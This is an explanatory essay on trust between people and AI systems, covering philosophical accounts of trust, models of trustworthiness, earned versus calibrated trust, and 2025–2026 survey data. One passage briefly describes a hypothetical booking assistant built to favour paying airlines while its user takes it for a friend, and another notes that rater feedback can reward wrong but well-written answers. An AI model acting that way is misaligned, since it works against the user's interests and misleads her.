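# Trust between people and AI systems: how it is earned, and how it is merely produced

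## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, because she expects it to do what she trusts it to do. The subject draws on older work in organisational psychology on trust between people at work, in engineering on how operators use automated controls, and in philosophy on promises, goodwill and betrayal. Writers in these fields use "trust" in slightly different senses, and ordinary speakers use the word more loosely. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that someone who says she trusts an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that she could fall back on it when unsure, that it is somehow sincere or good, or merely that she uses it.

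### One question about two medicines

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache late in the evening and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot should warn her against it, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. It answers within seconds, in clear and friendly prose, and she has to decide whether to act on the answer.

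If she acts on the chatbot's answer, she relies on it, whether or not she trusts it. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) borrow the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of relying on something to do a thing as acting on the supposition that it will do it, as people do with seat belts and heating systems. She can rely on the chatbot without trusting it, perhaps because every pharmacy has closed and a doubtful answer seems better than none. She can also trust it without relying on it. She might believe the answer but still ring a night line because of the risk of bleeding. Researchers have observed both patterns. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones,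 yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either.

A chatbot's trustworthiness is its capacity to do what its user trusts it to do, in this case to give correct answers about drug interactions. The user's opinion of the chatbot doesn't change that capacity. People, too, can be trusted without being trustworthy. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and they may have had reasonable grounds to, since people who hold such posts are normally doctors. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) allow for this case by distinguishing trust that is reasonable given a person's evidence from trust in someone who deserves it. In the sense that matters for AI,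 trust is earned only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

### Two models that most research uses

The standard psychological account of trust was first developed to describe trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do some particular thing, whether or not one can monitor them. In this model, trust grows out of three judgements. A patient who trusts her pharmacist judges his ability (whether he knows which drugs interact), his benevolence (whether he cares what happens to her or only about the sale) and his integrity (whether he keeps to principles she accepts, such as being honest about a remedy's risks). Her general readiness to trust people also plays a part. Whether she acts on her trust depends on how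 much is at risk, and the outcome informs her later judgements.

All three are judgements about the pharmacist, and any of them can be wrong. Psychologists who follow the model often call these judgements "trustworthiness", which can be confusing because perceived ability can differ from actual ability.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, brought trust into the study of machines that take over tasks from human operators. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it inappropriately, violating assumptions on which it depends, and disuse it when they reject help it could have given. Either mistake can compromise safety and waste money. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals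 when she is uncertain and vulnerable. An attitude is one step further from action than the willingness in Mayer's definition, since a user can think well of an autopilot and still be unwilling to let it land the plane.

Lee and See divide the grounds for this attitude into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how well, such as how often the chatbot gets drug interactions right. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task, such as whether the chatbot looks answers up in a drug database or composes them from patterns in text. Purpose is why its designers built it, such as whether the company wanted to inform patients or to keep them chatting. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence.

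The correspondence is only rough because benevolence is an odd quality to attribute to a machine. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, describe how researchers first applied Mayer's three factors directly to technology, then met objections that technology has no will of its own or moral agency. McKnight and colleagues responded in 2011 with substitutes that a machine can have: functionality, reliability and helpfulness, the last of which doesn't require software to care about the user.

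Five qualities come up often when people explain why they trust an AI system. They fit the two models roughly as follows.

| Quality | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability | Performance |
| Consistency | Ability or integrity | Performance or process |
| Empathy | Benevolence | Purpose |
| Fairness | Integrity | Process |
| Moral values | Integrity and benevolence | Process and purpose |

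Accounts of trust differ on where consistency belongs. Bisconti and colleagues put it under integrity, beside honesty, which makes sense for people because someone who keeps her word week after week shows character. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) groups predictability with competence instead. According to that review, these two contribute to "cognitive" trust, which is confidence in someone's skill and reliability, while benevolence and integrity contribute to "affective" trust, which grows from feeling cared for. For a chatbot, grouping consistency with competence seems safer, since a program can give the same wrong answer about warfarin every time, and users can't then infer honesty from its consistency.

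Expressions of empathy also mean something different coming from a machine than from a person. A stranger who looks concerned about someone's broken-down car probably wants to help, because compassion in people comes with a motive to relieve suffering. Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that people make the same inference about chatbots, which easily produce compassionate sentences but have not been shown to have that motive.

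Trust in machines depends on more than performance. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which people strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient. They separate performance trust from moral trust, and count sincerity as part of moral trust. Sincerity rarely came up with older decision software, but it does with chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" because they state falsehoods confidently.

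### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Philosophers mostly agree that trust involves reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what else it requires. Whether anyone can trust a chatbot depends on the answer.

The sceptics start from what happens when trust fails. If a friend reveals a secret, the injured person feels betrayed and can reasonably demand an apology. If her car does not start, she may be annoyed, but it would be silly to expect remorse from the car. Annette Baier explained the difference by saying that when we trust people, we count on their goodwill towards us and not merely on their behaviour. Katherine Hawley explained it by commitment, since we trust people to do what they have committed themselves to do. On a closely related view, which Durán and Pozzi call normative in their survey of the dispute, the trusted party must be able to bear responsibility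 and take blame. Zanotti and colleagues set out the resulting argument against trusting AI before answering it. It holds that nothing is trustworthy unless it has the right motives, goodwill or obligations, and that AI systems have none of these, so no AI system is trustworthy. On this argument, AI systems are not untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines for "trustworthy AI", called the idea "conceptual nonsense".

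Some sceptics also object on moral grounds. Joanna Bryson warns that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines to shift blame to the software. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that if patients learn to equate trust with accuracy, a physician who is less accurate than a program will seem less trustworthy, even though she, unlike the program, can care about the patient.

One common reply is that people do treat AI as something to trust. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence about how people think and speak, but it does not address the sceptics' claim that these people are making a mistake. Manzini and colleagues argue instead that reliance presupposes law-like regularity, and that AI systems are too opaque and changeable for that, so dealing with them involves the uncertainty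 typical of trust. But uncertainty alone does not seem to be enough for trust, since a sailor is uncertain about the wind and does not trust it in any sense that Baier would recognise.

Zanotti and colleagues give a better answer. They concede the point about friendship but deny that it settles the matter. They propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a shared core. In both, the trusting person is vulnerable and needs reliability, but reliability is not enough. Durán and Pozzi discuss an example that illustrates this last point, though they use it for a different purpose. A neural network reportedly distinguished photographs of criminals from photographs of other people with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure were sound, a judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their mouth would violate that person's rights. Greater accuracy would not supply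 what is missing, and neither would goodwill from the network.

Other philosophers, as Masotti describes their view, hold that a person or system is trustworthy only if it is reliable because it shares the relevant values of whoever trusts it. The case for this is strongest when nobody can spell out the task beforehand. Manzini and colleagues imagine an assistant that organises a birthday party without instructions for each step. Its record with past parties is little help in predicting what it will do when the venue cancels and the only alternative would exclude a guest in a wheelchair. If the assistant weighs such things the way the user would, she has a reason to leave the decision to it.

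One objection is that people trust pharmacists and judges whose outlook on life they would dislike if they knew it. A defender can reply that only the values bearing on the task must match, so a pharmacist has to care about his patients' health but may vote as he likes. (Whether similar values make people more trusting is a separate, empirical question.) It is harder to say what it would take for a machine to be reliable *because of* its values. Masotti thinks most current systems are not, and gives the example of Replika, a companion app that he thinks serves to maximise subscriptions. He leaves open that later systems might be. Unlike the goodwill view, this account gives engineers a goal, though nobody yet agrees on how to tell whether they have met it.

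Others think trust requires less. *Caveat usor* (2023) treats trust as a cluster of attitudes. Some of these require feelings, motives or a moral status that current AI systems lack, as sceptics say, but one is simply to stop questioning whether a thing is doing its job. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues have developed a similar idea for hospitals. A physician new to a system that recommends treatments compares its recommendations with her own judgement and keeps revising her opinion of it. After enough good results she stops checking, and on their account her reliance then becomes what they call simple trust, which does not depend on the machine's motives.

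Durán and Pozzi object that this may still be reliance, since relying on something need not involve constant monitoring. People rely on bridges they have never inspected. The objection is fair as a point about the word "trust". But once the physician stops checking, the system's next error reaches a patient, so the thin notion describes something important even if "trust" is the wrong name for it.

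Some philosophers defend a richer notion of trust in AI that does not require the machine to have a mind. Philip Nickel holds that a physician trusts an AI system when she gives it some of her own discretion and expects it to work as it should, an expectation its designers are obliged to meet. Critics answer that she is then really trusting the designers. Margit Sutrop accepts this and holds that talk of trust in AI is talk of trust in the people and institutions behind it. But systems that learn can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and it is unclear how far trust in the makers covers such behaviour. Georg Starke and colleagues instead ascribe a minimal agency to AI. They compare it to a key that its owner cannot remove from the lock without locking the door, so that the key helps to enforce a rule of the house. The objection is roughly that such minimal agency does not bring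 responsibility, since hardly anyone would hold the key responsible for a burglary. Mitja Kara reports another proposal, by Simion and Kelp (2023), who call a system trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its function within ethically acceptable limits.

In practice, the dispute matters mostly for law and blame. Mark Ryan, a sceptic, wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Zanotti and colleagues reply that official guidelines would lose content, because technical robustness is only one of the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which also include fairness, privacy and human oversight. They are right about the content, though a regulator could surely demand fairness without using the word "trust". Blame is more serious. If the woman with the headache takes ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and bleeds, Bryson, Nickel and Sutrop would all send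 her complaint to the people who built and sold the system. Anyone who treats the chatbot itself as the trusted party has to explain why the complaint should not stop with the chatbot.

The dispute matters much less to someone deciding whether to follow an AI system's answer. Every defender of trust in AI in Durán and Pozzi's survey accepts that the system must first be reliable, and the sceptics ask for reliability too. Mayer's definition is useful here because a person can be willing to be vulnerable to a chatbot whether or not the chatbot is capable of betraying her.

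### Competence, alignment and the company behind the chatbot

What a user can expect of a chatbot depends a good deal on how its developers made it. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to improve its predictions. The model learns a great deal about medicine this way, and also about medical myths, because the text contains both. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to change how it behaves.

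Many developers also train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that this model scores its answers higher. The method has made chatbots far more useful. But raters can only reward what they notice. If a rater with no medical training prefers a wrong answer about warfarin because it reads well, the method will favour similar answers.

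In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is trust that a system has the skill its task needs. Alignment trust is trust that it has the right aims towards the user and others, and Manzini and colleagues explicitly say that this covers both benevolence and integrity in Mayer's model. They also say that users can place each kind of trust in the assistant or in its developer. (All six of these authors wrote from Google or Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants.) The assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. This requires developers who have the skill to build such capabilities, and the skill, motives and commitments to align them.

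The woman who asks about ibuprofen is therefore trusting more than she may notice. She expects the chatbot to be accurate enough about pharmacology, and the company to have tested it well enough to find out if it isn't. Because her question is medical, she may also assume that the chatbot is committed to her health, as a doctor is professionally obliged to be. Manzini and colleagues warn about this assumption, which comes from the chatbot's role and not from anything the user knows about it.

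Two of their examples show how differently alignment trust can go wrong. In one, a developer fine-tunes a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their ailments. The assistant gives compelling but unsafe advice that no physician would endorse. The developer may have meant well, and the authors class the case as accidental misalignment, though it could as easily count as a failure of competence, and a patient could not tell which. In the other, an assistant books holidays for a user who thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes. It is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. The assistant may be very good at booking, and further tests of its skill would not reveal the problem, which lies in what the developer wants.

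Users are badly placed to find this out. The developer knows what the system optimises for and which safety checks it has passed, but the user generally does not. There may also be several developers, since one company often trains the model and another turns it into a product. People regularly deal with strangers and large institutions under similar conditions, and Manzini and colleagues, following some philosophers, say that people in this position have "confidence". A patient in an unfamiliar hospital knows nothing of the staff's motives, but she goes ahead because laws, certificates and professional norms constrain what they do. Manzini and colleagues argue that when the other party's interests may conflict with one's own, the relationship should depend on such assurances and guarantees, which reduce the need for trust.

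## When is trust earned, and when is it only felt?

Two people can trust the same medical chatbot equally for different reasons. Suppose one has checked thirty of its answers against the leaflets in her medicine cabinet, while the other likes its calm tone and tidy design. If the company replaced the language model with a worse one, the first user would probably notice after a while and trust the chatbot less, while the second would trust it as much as before. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases a definition on this difference, calling the first user's trust "warranted" and the second's "unwarranted". "Earned" and "unearned" are plainer words for the same thing.

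### Risk, a contract and a cause

On this account, nobody trusts a system without running a risk. A loan officer who uses AI-produced credit scores runs one because a wrong score may leave the bank with a default. To trust the scores, she has to see a default as both unwelcome and possible. If she had already worked out the applicant's prospects for herself, she would not be trusting the system, however much she liked it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experimenters learn nothing about trust by asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. Of the seven collections of language tasks they examined, all used in research on explanations, only two or three demanded enough effort and had enough at stake to be suitable, by their rough measures.

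People also trust a system to do something specific. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, a term from philosophical work on trust and commitment. The contract may be to give correct answers, to protect privacy or not to discriminate by race, and a system can keep one contract while breaking another. A contract also covers only certain circumstances. A program that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones.

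Even when a system's contract is only to give correct answers, trusting it may depend on knowing which cases it gets right. Consider a hypothetical credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation of how it works then shows that it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, who apply in equal numbers. The model is still right half the time overall, but the loan officer can now use the scores of salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues infer that trust in a model's correctness is never trust in its general performance, and is always trust that one can tell its good cases from its bad ones. That seems too strong, because a patient can reasonably trust a blood test that is right 999 times in 1,000 without knowing anything about the exception. But the point holds for systems that fail often, and it explains why a good average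 may be of little use to someone with an unusual case.

The third element is the cause of the trust. A person's trust is earned if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's capacity to keep the contract would change how much she trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two tend to occur together, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. If a user trusts the system because of the interface, engineers could make the model worse and she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unearned, even if by luck the model is excellent.

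Distrust can also be earned, when the system's incapacity causes it. It is more than a lack of trust, because it includes a belief that the system will fail. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) argues that people may do better to actively distrust an untrustworthy system than merely not to trust it. A driver with no opinion about her car's self-driving mode may leave it on in a snowstorm, whereas a driver who distrusts it in snow will switch it off.

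### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of earned trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system really reaches its answers and approve of that kind of reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

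An explanation can fail to earn trust in two ways. If it sounds sensible but doesn't describe what the system did, the user is approving of reasoning that never took place. And if the user doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like, even a decision procedure short enough to read in a minute won't earn their trust. Most patients are in this position when they read about how the liver breaks down drugs, so experts can use explanations as a source of trust more easily than the public can.

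Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when people trust a doctor for her long record of correct diagnoses. This trust is earned only if the system is good and the evaluation is sound. A sound evaluation uses cases like those users will bring, and a system can pass it only if it can do what it is trusted to do. An evaluation can fall short of this even when every answer is marked correctly. Suppose a chatbot scores well on multiple-choice questions about whether two named drugs interact. A user with a headache might type only the brand name of a painkiller and forget to mention that she takes warfarin. The score doesn't show whether the chatbot would ask what else she takes. Records of real conversations would be more realistic, but often nobody has established the right answers to them, and the evaluators can't choose which cases turn up.

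According to *Formalizing Trust*, a record of behaviour can earn trust without any explanation. This does not support the view, held by many writers on AI, that explanation is essential to trust. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that explainability is necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI.

### Change the system and measure again

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how good the system really is, and measure the trust again.

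Suppose two groups of people use a chatbot that answers 90% of their questions about medicines correctly. Both groups rate their trust in it at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The experimenters then degrade the chatbot until it answers only 60% correctly, let people keep using it, and ask them to rate their trust again. The results below are invented.

| | Trust at 90% accuracy | Trust at 60% accuracy | Change |
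|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.5 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| Group B | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |

Before the change, the groups would have looked the same in a survey. The change showed that Group A's trust depended largely on how well the chatbot answered, while Group B's hardly did. If Group B's trust kept falling at the same rate, a chatbot that got every question wrong would still score 4.9, well above the middle of the scale.

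The experiment needs a third group whose chatbot stays the same, because people's answers may drift simply because they are asked twice. If that group's average also falls by 0.2, the degraded model had no effect on Group B. The experimenters must also change only the model's accuracy, because a degraded model may write clumsier sentences, and Group A may have reacted to those. Group A's average could also mislead, since it would still be 3.5 if half the members had dropped to 1.5 and the other half had not moved.

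Group B's result has two possible explanations. Its members may have trusted the chatbot for its manner, or they may have cared about accuracy but had no way to know that the answers had got worse. Few people learn whether a chatbot was right about a drug interaction unless something goes badly wrong. Their trust didn't follow the chatbot's quality during the experiment in either case, but the remedies would be different.

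Jacovi and colleagues count trust as earned if it is "theoretically possible" to change it by changing the system's capability. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly everyone's trust, since even the user who loves the interface would lose hers if the chatbot began recommending bleach for headaches. The definition is useful only if it allows for degrees, so that one can ask how far quality could decline before people responded. Jacovi and colleagues move in this direction when they write that the amount of change indicates the level of warranted trust. But if a Group C's trust fell from 5.5 to 2 when accuracy slipped from 90% to 88%, that trust would count as better earned than Group A's, even though the drop looks more like an overreaction.

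### The right amount of trust

Group C lacks calibration. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust leads people to follow a system where they shouldn't, and undertrust leads them to ignore good advice. As Ferrario and Loi (2022) object in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, the fact that trustworthiness causes someone's trust does not justify any specific level of it.

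Earned trust and calibrated trust are different properties, though Jacovi and colleagues write as though they were the same, and Scharowski follows them. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still responds to every change in temperature, while one stuck at twenty degrees is right whenever the room happens to be at twenty. Group A could be like the first thermometer, with trust that responds to the change in the chatbot but is too high both before and after it. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Lee and See had already separated the two properties in their work on automation, using "calibration" for the fit between trust and capability and "resolution" for how changes in capability change trust. The three-step experiment measures something close to resolution.

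Whether trust is calibrated is harder to establish, because nobody knows what score on a seven-point trust scale fits an accuracy of 60%. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, doubt that a degree of trust can match something like accuracy at all, and prefer to ask whether people judge the system correctly, which can be measured. If Group A's members think the degraded chatbot is right 75% of the time, they overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Earlier work cited in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that trust depends directly on such estimates. How much trust 60% accuracy deserves is a separate question that depends on the stakes, and it may be enough for film recommendations.

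Schlicker and colleagues also complain that researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean correct behaviour, that is, accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A user who knows that a chatbot is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust, but she may still act on a wrong answer, and in that case her reliance is not appropriate.

### Well placed, justified or earned

People who ask whether someone's trust is "warranted" may mean any of three things: whether the system is trustworthy, so that the trust is well placed; whether the person has good evidence, so that the trust is justified; or whether the system's trustworthiness caused the trust, so that the trust is earned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the word for both of the first two. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists instead call trust justified if it wasn't betrayed, which means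 that trust can be justified by luck alone.

Each of the three can occur alone. The user who trusts an excellent chatbot for its interface has trust that is only well placed. Trust can also be only justified. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about medicines and publishes the high score in good faith. Nobody knows that the questions had leaked into the chatbot's training data, so it could repeat the answers without being able to handle new cases. A patient who trusts the chatbot after reading the results has done nothing wrong, and is in much the same position as the patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist.

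Trust that is earned and nothing more is harder to find. Suppose the more accurate versions of a chatbot take longer to reply, and a user trusts slow replies because they seem thoughtful. She has no evidence that slower replies are better. Her trust still depends on the chatbot's quality, because if the company switched to a weaker version, the replies would come faster and she would trust them less. But the version she uses is right only 60% of the time, which is not good enough for advice about medicines.

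| Case | Well placed | Justified | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent chatbot, trusted for its interface | Yes | No | No |
| Poor chatbot, trusted for a leaked test | No | Yes | No |
| Poor chatbot, trusted for its slow replies | No | No | Yes |

Whether trust in the last case is earned depends on whether trustworthiness comes in degrees. If it is all or nothing, a poor chatbot has none that could cause trust, so the trust is not earned. If it comes in degrees, as accuracy does, a mediocre system can earn some trust, and here it does so by an accident that the user knows nothing about. To address this, Ferrario and Loi recommend only trust that is justified as well as warranted.

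Trust can rest on good evidence, and the system can be good, without the trust being earned. Suppose the hospital's test questions leak as before, but the chatbot is excellent anyway. The patient's trust is now justified and well placed. It is still unearned, because a poor chatbot would have got the same score, and if next month's version is worse, she will see the same reassuring result and act on it. Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, makes a similar distinction for trust in general. Trust can be both successful and competent, but he thinks it is more valuable when the success is connected to the competence in the right way, much as knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief. He looks for that connection in the skill of the person who trusts, while Jacovi and colleagues look at the system's effect on that person. For someone who is good at reading evidence,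 the two will usually coincide.

### How information about a system gets lost

Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly. Schlicker and colleagues compare them to someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes and infers from these signs that he is an extravert. In their trustworthiness assessment model, a user likewise judges a system from cues, meaning any information that seems relevant to its trustworthiness. The researchers call this judgment perceived trustworthiness, as opposed to actual trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring the properties that would warrant it.

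The model has four conditions for an accurate judgement, which can help identify what went wrong in Group B. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with the system's quality. A score on realistic questions about medicines is much more relevant than a famous brand. The cue must also be available, and it isn't if the company never publishes the score. The user must detect it, and she may not if the link to the score is faint or she is in a hurry. Finally, she must use it properly. Studies that Schlicker and colleagues cite suggest that laypeople often don't, because a few experiences of their own sway them more than results from large-scale testing do. A failure in any one condition is enough to make her judgement unreliable. If one of the first two fails, she can judge as well as anyone could and still be wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming her for it.

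Schlicker and colleagues also make trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want an app that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with at least 90% accuracy. If the app is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the first person. This seems right. In Jacovi's terms, the app keeps its contract with only one of its users. But Schlicker and colleagues also accept that people can raise a system's trustworthiness by expecting less of it. Lower expectations may well be more realistic, but they don't make wrong advice about warfarin any safer, so there is some reason to settle the contract first.

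Many cues come from other people. Suppose the woman with the headache trusts the chatbot only because her pharmacist recommends it. Her trust can still be earned, depending on what he would have said about a worse one. If he tests the chatbot regularly, would withdraw his recommendation if it declined, and would tell her so, then its quality causes her trust by way of him. Jacovi and colleagues accept such trust "by proxy", and add that the expert need not depend on the system himself, any more than a teacher who marks an essay does. But the link is easy to break. The pharmacist may have tested last year's version, or he may earn a commission. He may also have standards of his own, and be content with an app that works well on average when his customer needs one that works on dark skin. Schlicker and colleagues mention Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as a case in which the people who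 supplied the information meant to deceive. (Who should do the vouching, and how anyone can check on them, is a large subject in its own right.)

Jacovi and colleagues regard trust in the developer as trust between people, to which their definition doesn't apply. Given what they say about experts, it is hard to see why they treat the developer differently. A developer who would announce that its model had declined passes on information just as the pharmacist does. But unlike the pharmacist, the developer would lose money by doing so, which is a reason to doubt that it would make the announcement.

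A company may publish its chatbot's test results for the same reason that another trains its chatbot to sound warm: it wants people to trust the chatbot. But honest test results would have been worse if the chatbot had been worse, while the warmth would have been the same. So someone who trusts a system because of honest evidence has not simply been manipulated, even if the company chose that evidence to persuade her. The company also has to be honest about what it leaves out. If it runs twenty tests and publishes only the three best results, each may be accurate, but a poor chatbot would also have had three good results to publish.

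A polished interface can be weak evidence of a good model. As long as the companies that can afford good design are mostly those that can afford good models, a user who knows nothing else does slightly better by choosing the polished product. But this gives companies with poor models a reason to spend money on design, and the more of them do so, the weaker this evidence becomes. Humanlike manners are an even worse guide. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a developer can give them to any system, regardless of its capabilities, and that users often rely on them anyway.

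## How much do people trust AI, and how is that measured?

Pollsters usually measure trust in AI with a single question, and the result depends heavily on what the question is about. The same person may think that chatbots mostly get drug interactions right, doubt that AI treats everyone fairly, and distrust the companies that sell it. A poll about one of these opinions is poor evidence about the others.

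### Answers, technology and companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in the United States by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026. It asked how much of the time they think they can "trust the information generated by ...". 3% answered "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

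This question is about AI's outputs, and it is vague. "Most of the time" could mean 60% or 95%, and "information generated by AI" covers both a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and a faked video. The answers roughly show how reliable people think AI output is, which is only one part of being willing to be vulnerable to it.

Another question in the same poll came closer to measuring that willingness. Interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. But a tool can be more accurate than a radiologist and still miss things the radiologist would catch, so someone who trusted the tool a lot could sensibly want both.

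In 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries about AI more generally. The results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI. In the survey, 55% agreed that they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group, and 48% agreed that they trust companies using AI to protect their personal data. The two statements concern different risks, and someone could trust a company to prevent bias but still expect it to sell her data. The figures therefore don't show that people trust the technology slightly more than the companies.

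The public relations firm Edelman found that worldwide trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points going into 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Trust in nearly every other kind of institution also fell, including health care and education, so AI alone can't explain the decline.

Pollsters have also asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), dated 13 November, consists only of the question in its title. The question doesn't specify what the leaders are being trusted to do, so one respondent may have their honesty in mind and another their attention to safety. Generation Lab asked a more specific question when it surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 for the broadcaster CNBC in August 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So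 Passionately That It's Almost Hard to Believe*, gives the wording as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The share of respondents who distrusted each of the nine executives in the survey ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names as fears over jobs*.

The 65% who didn't trust Satya Nadella and the 35% who did add up to 100%, which leaves nobody undecided, though some young Americans probably have no view of him. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests, 47% said no, 5% said yes and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. The share saying no was up from 37% in April 2025, so the suspicion is real and growing, but a forced choice probably exaggerates it.

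People can distrust AI companies and still respect what they make. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the commercial pollster Morning Consult asked people whether they agreed with a list of favourable statements about US AI companies. The most positive associations were with usefulness, such as access to information and scientific research. The list also included statements about whether the companies sincerely want to limit harm and whether their leaders are credible. People seem to have more competence trust than alignment trust in these companies, and a question that mentioned only "AI" would mix the two.

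Even small differences in wording may affect survey results. Stanford HAI's report includes two surveys of Americans from spring 2025. Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", and the Pew Research Center found that 44% trusted it to regulate AI "effectively". Some of the 13-point gap may come from how the two organisations recruited respondents, and some from people who trust the government to regulate AI effectively but not responsibly.

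### Why countries differ

The largest survey that Stanford HAI reports on trust at work comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. Overall, 53% of employees said they trust AI for work and 58% said they use it there regularly or semi-regularly. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% reported regular use, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used AI regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Jones reports that Edelman also found lower trust in the United States than in China, by around 30 points for technology companies and by even more for AI companies.

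People in emerging economies may trust AI more because it has helped them more. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* notes that they also report more knowledge of AI and more benefits from it. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it and notice the benefits, and a survey taken once can't show which came first. Some of the link between trust and use may also come from how the researchers measured trust, which they did partly by asking whether people rely on AI outputs when making decisions.

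Jones offers a political explanation for high trust in China, where the state tightly controls information and press freedom is limited. People there may hear less about AI's failures or be careful about what they tell pollsters. But this can't be the general explanation, since trust is also high in India and Nigeria, whose media are much less uniform.

A third possibility is that the samples differ. The Melbourne survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, but a young graduate in Lagos who answers online surveys may still be keener on technology than one who doesn't. Stanford HAI notes that in data covering whole populations, AI adoption rises with a country's income per person, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern among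 the surveyed employees. I'm therefore wary of any claim that most Nigerians trust AI.

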